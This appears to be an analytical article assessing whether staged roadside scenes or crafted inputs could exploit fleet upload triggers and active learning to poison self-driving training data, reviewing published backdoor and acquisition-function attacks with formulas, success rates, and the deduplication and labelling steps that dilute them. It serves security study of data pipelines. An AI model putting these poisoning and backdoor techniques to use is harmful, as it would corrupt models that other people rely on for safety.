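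Engineers can combine these triggers, which usually makes them harder to set off on purpose. If a rule requires both an object and hard braking, a tyre on the verge won't trigger an upload unless the car brakes hard too.

### How often braking triggers are wrong

Road safety researchers have used braking triggers for years in naturalistic driving studies, in which volunteers drive as usual in cars with cameras and sensors. The triggers flag possible crashes and near-crashes in the recordings, and trained staff watch the video to see what happened. Researchers can then measure how often a trigger is right.

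The largest such study at the time was SHRP 2, which recorded about 3,400 American drivers between 2010 and 2013. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016) reports on a dozen triggers that researchers ran on 5.5 million trip files. The earlier 100-Car study used about 20 triggers, and *Using Functional Classification to Enhance Naturalistic Driving Data Crash/Near Crash Algorithms* (Sudweeks, 2015) gives results for 11 of them.

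| Study | What set off the trigger | Share confirmed on video |
|---|---|---|
| SHRP 2 (Hankey and colleagues) | Braking at 0.65 g or more | 22% |
| SHRP 2 | Driver pressing a button to report an incident | 15% |
| SHRP 2 | Braking at 0.3 g or more on a motorway | 8% |
| SHRP 2 | Anti-lock brakes switching on | 4% |
| 100-Car (Sudweeks) | Strong acceleration or braking | 32% |
| 100-Car | Short time to a collision ahead | 17% |
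| 100-Car | Sudden turning of the car to one side and back | 2% |

(0.65 g is about 6.4 metres per second squared.) Even the best braking trigger in SHRP 2 was wrong nearly four times out of five, although reviewers counted milder conflicts as "confirmed" along with crashes and near-crashes. The true error rate may have been higher, because reviewers began with the most violent events to find as many real ones as possible. The two studies' percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different thresholds and definitions of an event.

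Lowering the threshold added many candidates to check but relatively few confirmed moments. The 0.65 g trigger produced 9,256 confirmed moments, and its 22 per cent confirmation rate implies about 42,000 candidates. The motorway trigger, set at less than half that threshold, produced 4,274 confirmed moments from roughly 53,000 candidates. Some events appear in both counts because one hard stop can set off several triggers.

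In *Kinematic Discriminants of Deceleration Behavior Modes in Car-Following* (2026), a very low threshold picked up mostly mild slowing. The study used about 1.06 million observations of cars following one another on American highways. A rule that flagged slowing of at least 0.5 metres per second squared for one second found 492 events, of which 63 per cent were mild and only 4.9 per cent, or about 24, were hard braking. Longer braking was rarer, with 17 events at two seconds and 3 at four.

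A trigger can also react to something that has nothing to do with driving. In Google's system, a phone that fell on the floor could register as a violent movement. According to figures in Liu and colleagues' paper, phones connected to the car's own screen sent about one event every 16 kilometres, while other phones sent one about every 4 kilometres. People handling or dropping their phones may explain much of the difference. Google therefore used the simple trigger only to decide what to upload, and a larger model on its servers looked for real hard braking. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding real events with few false alarms, the larger model scored 0.83, compared with about 0.005 for a simple rule based on the phone's motion sensor.

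Carmakers avoid the problem that phones have because they can read speed directly from the wheels. But they still have to filter out clips of late stops and impatient drivers, and the volunteer studies suggest that most clips from a plain braking trigger will be of little interest.

Reviewers could still keep a staged scene. SHRP 2 defined a near-crash as any situation that requires the driver to make a rapid, unplanned manoeuvre to avoid a crash. Swerving around a tyre meets this definition even if someone else left the tyre in the lane on purpose, so the staged clip would count among the 22 per cent that reviewers kept. Carmakers may apply other criteria, but a developer looking for real hazards would probably want this clip too.

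### One car many times or many cars once

One car in the 100-Car study produced about 65,000 of the roughly 86,000 triggers for sudden turning. Sudweeks excluded that car from the analysis and thought such high counts were more likely to come from faulty hardware or data than from risky driving. In a fleet, a limit on how many clips each car can send would have blocked most of these.

Under the 30-minute limit in Tesla's patent, a car can make at most 16 captures in eight hours of driving. The 20-minute wait at the start doesn't change that total, because captures at 20 minutes, 50 minutes and so on up to 470 minutes also add up to 16. An owner trying to flood the developer with clips could therefore produce very few in a day.

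The limit is much less effective against a fixed scene on a busy road, which the person who set it up can leave unattended. If 200 different cars pass the scene once and each sends one clip, the developer receives 200 clips, more than 12 times as many, without any car coming near its own limit.

But 200 suitable cars are a lot to expect. A rough estimate of the number of clips is

N = V × e × c × r × s

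where V is the number of vehicles that pass, e is the fraction with the right equipment, c is the fraction of their owners who have agreed to data collection, r is the fraction of those cars running the relevant classifier at the time, and s is the selection rate for the scene. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20,000 vehicles pass in a day, 2 per cent are equipped, and half of their owners have agreed. That leaves 200 cars. If 40 per cent of them are running the classifier and it marks the scene half the time, the developer gets 40 clips.

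The patent's location rule could make up for much of this loss. If the server applies it after ten clips, when about 50 of the 200 cars have passed, the other 150 would all send a clip, for a total of 160.

Braking triggers involve smaller numbers, but these may stand out more. The 42,000 candidates in SHRP 2 are about one per 130 trip files, so 200 ordinary trips would produce one or two. If a staged scene made one driver in ten brake that hard, 200 cars would produce 20 at a single spot.

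Several things would reduce these totals in practice. If a campaign lasts only a day, like the one in the 2017 forum post, no cars will be checking for a scene that appears the day after, and r falls to zero. In a country where only one vehicle in 500 is equipped, the same road would produce 4 clips instead of 40. According to Tesla's disclosure, low battery power or poor connectivity can also limit what a car records and sends.

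The outsider also faces a trade-off over where to put the scene. A busy road has enough equipped cars, but the police or a road crew will probably remove a tyre from the lane long before 20,000 vehicles have passed. On a quiet road the tyre might stay for a week, but only a handful of suitable cars would pass it. An object on private land beside a busy road could last longer, provided the classifier detects something that belongs there.

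Obstructing a road is also an offence in many countries, and a person who causes a crash this way could face much more serious charges. The passing cars film the scene from several sides, and some may film the person setting it up.

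## Experiments on inputs built to be selected for training

Rules based on uncertainty are easier to exploit in a laboratory than from the roadside, because researchers have direct access to the model. Several groups have built inputs so that active learning would pick them for labelling, and most then retrained the model to see what had changed. None of this work involves a car, and almost all of it uses small images.

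The attacks target the acquisition function, but they have some bearing on upload triggers, which can use the same measures of uncertainty.

### Examples on the decision boundary

A classifier divides inputs into regions, one for each answer. At the decision boundary, where two regions meet, the two answers are tied. Active learning often picks the examples closest to this boundary. According to *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of attacks and defences, this "plays right into the adversary's hands", because an attacker who knows where the boundary is can put examples on it.

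The idea goes back at least to *Sampling Attack against Active Learning in Adversarial Environment* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2012), which described attacks on how an active learner samples its data. In *Adversarial Active Learning* (2014), Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues argued that security systems particularly need active learning, because attackers keep changing their methods and the classifiers constantly need new labels. Their paper also included an attack that added examples near the boundary of a simple classifier with two input features.

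That attack depended on assumptions that favoured the attacker. Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017; a different Miller) objected in *Adversarial Learning* that the attacker knew the classifier exactly after every round of labelling. The attacker also knew the true distribution of the data, which even developers can only estimate, and the attack seemed to need labellers who made mistakes near the boundary.

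Miller, Hu and colleagues then repeated the attack with labels that followed the true boundary. They used a linear classifier, whose boundary is the set of points where w · x + b = 0. The attacker takes an existing example x and moves it straight onto the boundary:

x′ = x − ((w · x + b) / ‖w‖²) w

If the boundary is the vertical axis, with w = (1, 0) and b = 0, the point (2.5, 1) moves to (0, 1), where the classifier is most uncertain. The attacker moves every example in the training pool this way and adds the one that should help the classifier least. In the next round, the attacker repeats the process with the new boundary.

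The first test used two overlapping clouds of 105 points each. The attack made the classifier less accurate for about the first 15 labels, but accuracy then recovered. Once the boundary was nearly right, more examples on the boundary could help refine it. The attack did more damage in a second test, which used 784-pixel images of handwritten fives and sixes. The active learner picked the planted images every time and improved much more slowly than it would have without them.

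Some of these pictures looked like a five and a six on top of each other. Another classifier labelled them, so the test doesn't show whether people would have accepted such pictures. Miller, Hu and colleagues point out that a person who can't tell what an example shows may reject it. The attack mostly wasted labels by delaying learning.

### Different pictures with the same features

An attacker may need to know only part of the model. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning*, Müller and Böttinger attacked a common shortcut in which the developer uses a large public network to turn pictures into lists of numbers, called features, and trains only a small classifier on them. Their attacker knows the public network but not the classifier or the acquisition function.

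The attacker adds faint noise δ to a picture x, choosing the noise that minimises

‖f(x + δ) − μ‖ + β‖δ‖

where f is the public network, μ is a fixed list of features (all zeros in the experiments), and β sets how much importance the attacker gives to keeping the noise faint. After this treatment, a horse, a dog and a bird all have nearly the same features. People still see a horse, a dog and a bird, and label them correctly. The small classifier therefore receives the same input again and again with different answers. It stays unsure about that input, so the active learner keeps asking for more of the same.

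Müller and Böttinger put 500 of these pictures into a pool of photographs of animals and vehicles from the STL-10 dataset, where they made up about an eighth of the pictures. The active learner started with 20 clean labelled pictures and used entropy to choose 500 more, all of which were altered ones. Random choice would have picked 12.6 per cent of the altered pictures. The classifier's accuracy was about 35 per cent, compared with 86 per cent without the attack.

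The result depended on the classifier. When Müller and Böttinger gave it two layers instead of one, the active learner picked 86 per cent of the altered pictures, and accuracy fell only from 84 to 70 per cent. They also found heavy selection of altered inputs with CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and with recordings of spoken commands. The classifiers for these two datasets were poor even without an attack, with accuracies of about 43 and 25 per cent.

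Tesla's trigger classifiers have a similar design, but the network they run on isn't public, so an outsider would first have to get a copy of it. The damage also disappeared when Müller and Böttinger retrained the feature network along with the small classifier. A fleet developer retrains the driving network regularly, so similar damage would probably not last, though the developer would still have paid for the labels.

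### Getting past a threshold and the labellers

A developer can easily notice a large drop in accuracy. In *Double-Cross Attacks*, Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher (2021) tried to avoid such a drop by planting a backdoor pattern, which leaves the model working normally until the pattern appears.

They attacked a system that judges each picture as it arrives. The system calculates a utility from the margin M(x), the gap between the model's two highest probabilities:

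u(x) = 1 − M(x)

The system sends the picture to people for labelling if u is above a threshold, and drops it otherwise. An upload trigger works in much the same way, so this is the closest of these experiments to what happens in a car. The attacker's picture only has to pass a fixed threshold, not score higher than every other picture in a pool.

The backdoor pattern has to make the model unsure but be hard for people to see. These aims conflict because stronger noise tends to confuse the model more but is also more visible. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues trained a separate neural network, called a generator, to produce the pattern. They penalised the generator whenever its pattern was too strong or too weak. When the strength was acceptable, they penalised it for leaving the model with a large margin. The generator learned to make patterns that confused the model without standing out.

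The attacker then adds the pattern to real pictures of one class, for example Rottweilers, which the labellers label correctly. After retraining, the model treats the pattern as a sign of a Rottweiler, and the attacker can add a stronger version to a picture of something else to make the model classify it as a Rottweiler.

This attacker doesn't know the model's parameters but can submit pictures to it. In one version, the model returns its probabilities, and the attacker also knows the acquisition function. In a harder version, the model returns only its answer, and the attacker treats a wrong answer as a sign that the model is probably unsure. Training the generator could take up to about 520,000 submissions.

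On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, although the altered pictures made up less than 0.1 per cent of the training examples (778 of 1.2 million in one case). The model's accuracy on normal pictures did not fall. The attack succeeded less often on smaller pictures. In the harder version, its success rate after 50 rounds of retraining averaged 68 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 48 per cent on SVHN, a set of house numbers from Google Street View.

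The attack worked better when it was repeated. In one test, 256 altered pictures in each of two rounds had more effect than 512 in a single round. Fleet learning also retrains the model repeatedly, so an attacker who can keep a scene in place may not need many clips from any one cycle.

The researchers also tried the pictures on Amazon SageMaker, a commercial service that combines active learning with human labellers. They set up their own model there so that the attack would affect no one else. By default, SageMaker sent a picture for labelling if the margin was below 0.5, and the researchers had designed theirs to meet a stricter limit of 0.3. SageMaker selected all the altered pictures for labelling.

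They then sent 1,000 pictures to the labellers, 210 of them altered. The labellers gave 98.1 per cent of the altered pictures the label the attacker wanted and marked the other four as "unsure". They labelled 99.1 per cent of the clean pictures correctly. Nobody had told them to look for tampering. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues did not retrain a model on these labels and relied on their earlier experiments for evidence of the effect of retraining.

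### What happens without tuning

An attacker could skip all this work, add a standard pattern to some pictures, and hope that the active learner selects enough of them. In *Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Mendez (2025) compared adding such patterns before the active learner selected its pictures with adding them to pictures it had already selected.

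Adding the patterns after selection worked better than adding them before on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. With one pattern, which slightly warps the picture, success on the digits was close to 100 per cent when Mendez added it after selection. When she added it before selection, which is the only option for someone staging a road scene, success fluctuated between about 60 and 100 per cent, probably because the active learner doesn't select some of the altered pictures.

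In a separate experiment with correct labels, the attacker could alter only pictures of the target class, and the active learner sometimes chose few of those. The traffic signs came in 43 classes, so if each class appeared equally often, a batch of 1,500 would contain about 35 signs of any one class. That is less than half of the 75 pictures that one setting allowed the attacker to alter. Mendez considers the number of classes a likely reason for the low success on this dataset.

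### Tuning each picture for uncertainty

Zhi and colleagues dealt with the selection problem directly. Their method, ALA, starts with pictures that are already difficult for the model and makes them harder. The attacker has a full copy of the model, including its parameters.

The attacker ranks the unlabelled pictures by entropy and looks through the top of the list for pictures of the target class. For each one, a program makes variants with added noise, blur, or different brightness and contrast. It adds the backdoor pattern to every variant, measures the model's entropy, and keeps the variant with the highest entropy. It then removes the pattern and repeats the process from that variant, for up to 15 rounds. The pattern that worked best was a wave of lighter and darker stripes across the whole picture.

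For the main experiment, Zhi and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10. They built the unlabelled pool from the dataset's 10,000 test pictures, distorting each until the model misclassified it. The active learner chose 1 per cent of the pool in each of ten rounds. With 0.5 per cent poisoning, the pool contained 50 poisoned pictures.

In the first round of selection, the entropy rule picked 23.8 per cent of the altered pictures before tuning and 89.4 per cent after 15 rounds of tuning. After tuning, altered pictures filled about 45 of the 100 places in the first batch, although the attacker had altered only one picture in 200. Over all ten selection rounds, they made up about 4.5 per cent of the pictures labelled, nine times their share of the pool. Random selection picked about four of them in total.

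Knowing the acquisition function mattered too. Zhi and colleagues tuned their pictures for entropy. A margin rule, which uses only the top two answers, picked 32.4 per cent of them in the first round, but a third rule, which selects pictures whose highest answer probability is low, picked 95.8 per cent.

The attack succeeded if the retrained model gave the target answer for a test picture containing the pattern. It succeeded 43.7 per cent of the time under the entropy rule and 16.4 per cent under random selection. The lowest possible figure is roughly 10 per cent, since one test picture in ten belongs to the target class anyway. To estimate a ceiling, Zhi and colleagues forced the active learner to take all the altered pictures in the first round, and the attack succeeded 46.0 per cent of the time. One of the rules slightly exceeded this, so it isn't a strict limit.

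Roughly half of the improvement over random selection came without any tuning. Under the entropy rule, the attack succeeded 29.7 per cent of the time when the attacker added the pattern to pictures that were already difficult for the model. The model's accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the attack.

The success rate of "up to 94%" in the paper's abstract comes from a different setting, with house numbers and twice the share of altered pictures. Random selection already reached 84.4 per cent in that setting, so exploiting the acquisition function added only about 10 percentage points. The table shows results for the striped pattern after 15 rounds of tuning.

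| Pictures | Share altered | Picked by entropy in first round | Success, entropy | Success, random | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 89.4% | 43.7% | 16.4% | 46.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 73.4% | 48.1% | 19.9% | 60.3% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 18.1% | 33.3% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 1% | 79.4% | 34.2% | 21.6% | 31.5% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 1% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 84.4% | 94.3% |

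Doubling the number of altered CIFAR-10 pictures raised success by less than 5 points. About 73 of the 100 pictures selected in the first round were altered, which left little room for more.

Selecting the altered pictures for training did not guarantee that the attack would work. With a second type of pattern on the house numbers, the entropy rule picked 62.3 per cent of the altered pictures in the first round, but the attack's success rate stayed at about 10 per cent. The model had trained on the pictures without learning to associate the pattern with the target class. A staged scene could also pass every selection step and still fail to teach the model the intended association.

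Zhi and colleagues did not test their claim that human annotators can't detect the changes. The labels in their experiments came from the datasets, and no one looked at the pictures. The wave had an amplitude of 50, which is about a fifth of the range if brightness ran from 0 to 255, as it usually does, and a person might well notice it. Double-Cross provides better evidence on this point because it used real labellers.

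Double-Cross used the acquisition function for poisoning four years before ALA, although ALA's abstract describes it as the first framework to do so. The ALA paper's reference list doesn't include Double-Cross. ALA adds separate tuning of each picture and a comparison of several acquisition functions.

### When the attacker has the wrong model

All of ALA's figures come from pictures tuned on the same model that later selected them. Zhi and colleagues also tested what happens when the two models differ, either in architecture or in the random values they started training from. In both cases, selection and success fell to about the level of random choice.

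Zhi and colleagues tried standard ways of making an attack transfer between models, including tuning it on several models at once and transforming the images. None solved the problem, and they conclude that how to attack selection without access to the model remains an open question.

This happens because two equally accurate models can produce uncertain predictions for different pictures. The more precisely the attacker tunes a picture to one model's decision boundary, the less reason there is to expect it to lie on another's. Suppose the attacker's own model assigns 50 per cent probability to each of two labels, for an entropy of 0.69. The developer's model has a slightly different boundary and assigns the same labels 95 and 5 per cent, for an entropy of 0.20, so the picture ranks far lower in the queue.

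This is the most important result for an outsider, who would normally have to work with a substitute model. Double-Cross and the work by Müller and Böttinger don't contradict it. Their attackers lacked the target model's full parameters, but one could submit pictures to it hundreds of thousands of times, and the other had a copy of its largest part. None of these attacks on uncertainty has worked without some access to the model that selects the data.

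A car's owner might get that access by copying the network from the car's computer, but the copy would be useful only until the next update. The developer might also rank uploaded clips with a newer model on its own servers, where pictures tuned on the car's network would probably do no better than random ones.

Testing scenes on the road instead would be very slow. A car that passed a new scene every minute, day and night, would need about a year to match the 520,000 submissions in Double-Cross. The owner also wouldn't get a confidence score for each scene.

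### Rules that look for variety or value

The experiments so far all attacked rules based on uncertainty, but some active learning systems look for variety instead. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) describes two of the best-known methods. Core-Set repeatedly picks the example that is farthest from anything already labelled or selected:

x* = argmax min ‖h(x) − h(z)‖

Here h gives an example's features, the minimum is over the examples z that are already labelled or selected, and the maximum is over the unlabelled examples x. BADGE combines variety with uncertainty. It estimates how each example would change the model's final layer in training and picks examples whose changes differ from one another.

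A rule like Core-Set should limit attacks that rely on repetition. Once it has picked one clip of a staged tyre, other clips of the same tyre score lower because they are close to the first. The same would apply to the pictures with identical features that Müller and Böttinger made, because the distance between them would be almost zero. A single very unusual scene, however, would be far from everything else and might be among the first the rule picked.

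This is only reasoning from the definitions, because there seems to be no published attack on either method as of December 2026. Zhi and colleagues left such rules to future work and expected attacks on them to need different criteria, perhaps based on distances between features. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues thought more advanced rules would not prevent their attack, but they tested only the margin.

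A developer could also rank data by how much it improves the model, which researchers call data valuation. Companies could use this to decide how much to pay data suppliers. Zhi and colleagues suggest that data valuation has the same weakness as active learning, and there is some evidence for this. In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) showed that one participant in shared training could add small batches of synthetic data to greatly inflate the measured value of its contribution without making the model less accurate.

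Unlike a person at the roadside, that participant takes part in the training itself. The attacker in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) is even less like an outsider, because it calculates the scores and changes the model to raise the value of unchanged data.

A more relevant attack, in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024), creates realistic examples that are outliers compared with the target model's training data, without needing that data or the details of the model. Rarity may be easier to guess than uncertainty because it depends more on the data than on a particular model's decision boundary. For example, anyone can guess that a sofa in the road is rare in driving data, but it is much harder to know whether a particular model would be unsure about it.

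Developers of language models also select training data, often by scoring the quality of each text. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe!* (2026) tested several such methods on data that included harmful examples. The methods reduced the number of poisoned examples but did not consistently prevent poisoning. They could also discard useful data, and some high-scoring texts pushed the model in a similar direction to harmful ones.

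### From picture files to roads

The laboratory attackers controlled every pixel of the files they added. Someone staging a scene on a road controls only an object or two, not the road, the weather or other traffic. The noise in Double-Cross and the stripes in ALA covered whole pictures, including background such as the sky, which someone staging a scene can't alter.

The pictures were also much simpler. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 by 32 pixels and shows one object, which the model assigns to one of ten classes. A driving model receives video from several cameras and produces a path, so there may be no single list of probabilities from which to calculate entropy. ImageNet's photographs are larger, but they are still images, and none of the experiments used video or included an upload trigger.

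Faint noise would also have to survive being filmed. The lens blurs fine detail, the light changes, and compression removes small differences between neighbouring pixels, which are often the differences the attacker has tuned.

The distance to the camera changes as well. In an invented example, a panel 60 centimetres wide appears 12 pixels wide from 50 metres away and 60 pixels wide from 10 metres. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers those 40 metres in two seconds, and the pattern appears at a different size in every frame. A pattern tuned for one size may have no effect at others.

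The panel might not have to work for long. If the camera records 30 frames per second, those two seconds contain 60 frames, and a simple trigger may mark the clip if just one of them passes the threshold. Other cars will also have chances to record the panel from slightly different angles. But a developer can easily require a high score over several frames in a row, and a clip that passes the trigger because of one frame may still rank low when active learning scores the whole recording.

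## How uploaded clips become a share of the training set

A clip that sets off a trigger joins the fleet's other uploads, and its effect on the model depends partly on how much of the training data it and similar clips make up. Before training, the developer changes that share by throwing clips out, removing repeats, labelling the rest and giving some kinds of scene extra weight. Some of these steps increase the influence of repeated staged scenes, while others reduce it.

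### How a trigger changes the mixture

Let p be the fraction of all the moments a fleet encounters that show a particular rare scene. The upload rules pick a fraction qₛ of those moments and a fraction q₀ of all others. Out of N moments, the developer receives N·p·qₛ clips with the scene and N·(1 − p)·q₀ without it. Dividing the first number by the total removes N, so the scene's share of the uploads is

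p·qₛ / (p·qₛ + (1 − p)·q₀)

The earlier example of a rare scene used invented selection rates, with qₛ at 0.5 and q₀ at 1 in 10,000. At those rates, if a fleet encounters 100 million moments and 100 of them show a tyre in the road, the developer gets 50 clips of tyres and about 10,000 others. The rare scene again makes up 0.5 per cent of the dataset, whereas a random sample of the same size would probably contain no tyres.

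Suppose someone leaves a tyre by the road and 40 suitable cars pass it. At the same selection rate, the cars send 20 clips. These are only 0.2 per cent of the dataset but 29 per cent of the 70 tyre clips.

The staged share of the class is 40qₛ / (100qₛ + 40qₛ), and qₛ cancels, leaving 40 out of 140, or 29 per cent. A stricter or looser threshold would therefore change how many tyre clips arrive but not the fraction that were staged, as long as staged and natural tyres are equally likely to set off the trigger. The trigger raises the share of the dataset that shows tyres, but staged clips make up a large share of the class because natural tyres are rare. If the fleet had met 100,000 natural examples, the same 20 staged clips would be 0.04 per cent of the class.

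### What the first check removes

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo built a public dataset of unusual driving situations. Software searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs and kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1 per cent. People then reviewed the results and kept 30 per cent of them, which left about 0.03 per cent of the original driving. One of the dataset's eleven categories covers rare objects in the road, such as animals and furniture, and is among the three largest.

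A check like this discards scenes that turn out to be ordinary. A staged tyre would still pass, and it gains weight as other clips disappear. If the reviewers in the tyre example kept all 70 tyre clips but only 30 per cent of the other 10,000, the staged clips would rise from 0.2 to about 0.65 per cent of the dataset. They would still be 29 per cent of the class. (The rest of the example assumes that reviewers keep everything.)

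The reviewer may be a model rather than a person. In Karpathy's patent, a highly accurate model can confirm that a clip shows the wanted object. This model could run on the developer's servers, where it can be much larger than any model in the car.

### Removing near-duplicates

Repeated scenes lose the most weight when the developer removes near-duplicates. Software first turns each clip into a list of features, also called an embedding. It then compares two clips, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

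cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A similarity of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. With only two numbers per clip, (0.9, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.3) have a similarity of 0.99, while (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9) have a similarity of 0.42.

Comparing every pair of clips in a large collection would take far too long, so developers usually group similar clips and compare only within each group. *Cosmos 3* (2026), Nvidia's report on a family of models for robots and vehicles, describes sorting video clips into 20,000 groups before looking for near-duplicates. The team also removed examples with a similarity above 0.95 from another part of the training data, which pairs pictures and videos with text.

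An earlier Nvidia report, *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025), compares each new clip with those already in the collection and favours older and higher-resolution versions. Under that rule, a natural clip could keep out a very similar staged one, or the reverse, depending on which arrived first. About 4 per cent of clips passed all the filters, compared with 30 per cent in the previous version. Those figures come mostly from general video and also reflect picture-quality filters, so they don't show how many fleet clips a carmaker would drop as duplicates.

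How many of the 20 staged clips remain depends on the rule for filtering similar clips. *VidaForge* (2026), a set of tools for preparing video training data, gives examples of two such rules. It keeps one of four nearly identical clips of a rainy street, but 20 per cent of six less similar clips of markets, which rounds up to two. The first rule would leave one of the staged tyre clips, and the second would leave four.

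If two staged clips remain, they make up 4 per cent of the class, down from 29 per cent. This assumes that the 50 natural clips all show different tyres, but several cars can film the same tyre before someone clears it away. If the 50 clips came from only ten tyres and the software kept two clips of each, the staged clips would be 2 out of 22, or 9 per cent.

Developers sometimes have good reasons to keep several recordings of one place. *OSCAR* (2026), which describes a video model for robots, doesn't count clips of the same scene as duplicates if the movements in them differ substantially. A carmaker with a similar rule might keep one clip of a car braking for the tyre, another of a car swerving and a third of a car changing lanes early. These different responses are useful for learning to drive, but keeping them all would also leave a single staged scene with a larger share of the training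 set.

Other rules only remove repetition within one drive. *BLUE* (2026), which describes a driving model that also uses language, thins out the nearly identical frames that a car records while it waits at a red light. From a run of L such frames it keeps

k = max(2, ⌈√L⌉)

where the brackets mean rounding up. A run of 100 frames becomes 10, and the whole training set shrinks by about 15 per cent. This would stop one car parked beside a staged object from contributing hundreds of almost identical frames. It wouldn't affect 20 clips from 20 cars, because it compares only neighbouring frames.

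### Labelling by people and software

Labelling staged clips correctly doesn't change how many there are, and it takes time that the developer could have spent on natural ones. If there is only time to label 35 of the 70 tyre clips, and labellers pick them at random, about 10 will be staged, leaving about 25 natural examples instead of 35.

People label a shrinking part of this data. CleanTechnica reported from Tesla's AI Day in 2021 that the company had more than 1,000 in-house labellers and still couldn't keep up. Tesla was therefore building a system that used large neural networks on its servers to automatically label clips of 45 seconds to a minute. According to Dynamically Typed, the dataset from Tesla's 221 triggers contained six billion labelled objects. At ten seconds per object, 1,000 people would have needed about eight years of full-time work to label them all by hand.

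The balance has since moved further towards software labelling. *Cosmos 3* includes more than 10,000 driving videos in which people labelled the driver's decisions and the reasons for them, and about 1.1 million that software labelled. At that ratio, a staged clip would have roughly a 1 per cent chance of reaching a human labeller.

Errors in automatic labels can also reduce a staged scene's influence. *ZYT-World* (2026) describes a model that generates driving video for simulation, using labels taken straight from the software in the cars even though some objects will be missing. If that software doesn't recognise a staged tyre, the tyre appears in the video but not in the labels. The same would happen to tyres that weren't staged, perhaps more often, since snow or other objects may partly hide them.

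Xu and colleagues point out that training a network to go directly from camera images to driving reduces the need for people to label intermediate things such as objects. The network can learn from the path the driver took, so a clip could go into training without anyone having looked at it.

### Giving rare scenes more weight

Ordinary driving makes up most of the collection even after triggers have selected which clips to upload. The developer can discard some of the common clips or train the model on the rare ones more often. *ZYT-World* sorted recordings from production cars by weather, time of day, speed and manoeuvre, then discarded many clips from the common combinations. This step removed more clips than any other filter. Afterwards there were about two daytime clips for every night-time one, although 93.7 per cent of the clips were still recorded in dry weather.

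None of those categories concerns objects in the road. A clip of a tyre in the road on a dry afternoon would count as ordinary driving, and the software might discard it, staged or not. How balancing affects a staged scene therefore depends on which classes the developer chooses.

*World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* describes a different approach, in which Nvidia chose 3.1 million driving clips to match a target mixture, including different regions, weather, traffic, and unusual structures such as tunnels and tollbooths. With a fixed target, staged clips can't enlarge a class, but they can displace natural ones. If the target were 50 tyre clips and the developer chose them at random from the 70, about 14 would be staged.

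Training on a rare class more often increases the weight of every clip in that class. Suppose the developer wants tyre clips to make up 5 per cent of training examples. Before duplicate removal, it would have to train on each tyre clip about 7.5 times as often as on each of the others. The staged clips would make up 29 per cent of that 5 per cent, or 1.4 per cent of all training examples.

| Staged clips left | Share of tyre clips | Share of dataset | Share of training with tyres raised to 5% |
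|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (no duplicates removed) | 29% | 0.20% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 7% | 0.04% | 0.37% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.02% | 0.19% |

With two clips left, the extra weight almost exactly offsets the duplicate removal, and the staged scene again makes up about 0.2 per cent of training. However, two clips repeated ten times show the tyre from fewer angles than 20 separate recordings would.

There is evidence that repeating difficult examples improves a model. In *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection*, Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues (2020) let Nvidia's active-learning system select both new images and ones it had already used. After three rounds, the training set had 700,000 images, of which about 402,000 were distinct. The resulting object detector scored 73.2 out of 100, compared with 69.0 for one trained on the full collection of about 850,000 images. A developer who adopted this method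 would also repeat a staged image for as long as it remained difficult for the model.

Developers can also look for more clips that resemble a known failure. Dynamically Typed lists this as a step in Tesla's loop. *AXE* (2026), an entry in a driving competition, used failures, written descriptions and visual features to choose extra training clips, and the team kept 1,400 different clips after four rounds of selection. If a staged scene is unlike anything else in the archive, the clips most similar to it will be other recordings of the same scene, and such a search could bring in all of them.

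Artificial scenes may dilute the staged ones. *Cosmos 3* adds simulated traffic situations, including rare ones, to its training data, and *HelloWorld* (2026) describes a model that can generate what a recorded scene would have looked like if the car had driven differently. Adding 200 simulated tyre clips to the 52 clips left after duplicate removal would reduce the staged share of the class from 4 per cent to 0.8. But if the developer generated several versions of every clip, staged and natural alike, the staged share would stay at 4 per cent.

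### Combining new clips with old ones

The worked example treats the new uploads as the whole dataset, but the developer usually has older tyre pictures, including at least the hundred or thousand used to train the trigger classifier. With 100 of them in the training set, the 20 staged clips would be 12 per cent of the class, and with 1,000 they would be 1.9 per cent. Karpathy's patent also allows for replacing some of the old data. If the new clips replaced all the old tyre pictures, the staged clips would still be 29 per cent of the class.

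In the patent, the developer also splits the new data into a training set and a validation set, which engineers use to check the finished model. The check is too easy if near-duplicates end up in both sets. If a tenth of the clips were set aside for validation at random, about two of the 20 staged clips would be among them, and the model would be credited with recognising a tyre it had effectively already seen.

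A developer can also decide how many clips to take from each source by estimating what they would add. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, do this with a method called MOSAIC. It divides the available clips into groups, runs small training experiments, and estimates how much n clips from each group would improve the driving score:

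ΔU(n) = a(1 − e^(−n/τ))

Here a is the largest improvement the group can provide, and τ determines how quickly additional clips stop helping. MOSAIC then adds clips one at a time, each from the group whose next clip is expected to bring the largest improvement.

This would limit a staged scene if the scene had its own group. With a = 1 and τ = 5, the first clip would add 0.18 points and the twentieth only 0.004. But Dimlioglu and colleagues used broad groups, such as four cities or six types of scene, and twenty clips would hardly change the estimate for a whole city. Within each group, MOSAIC ranks clips by how the current model performs on them, so recordings of the same scene could end up close together in the ranking.

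### What developers gain from selection

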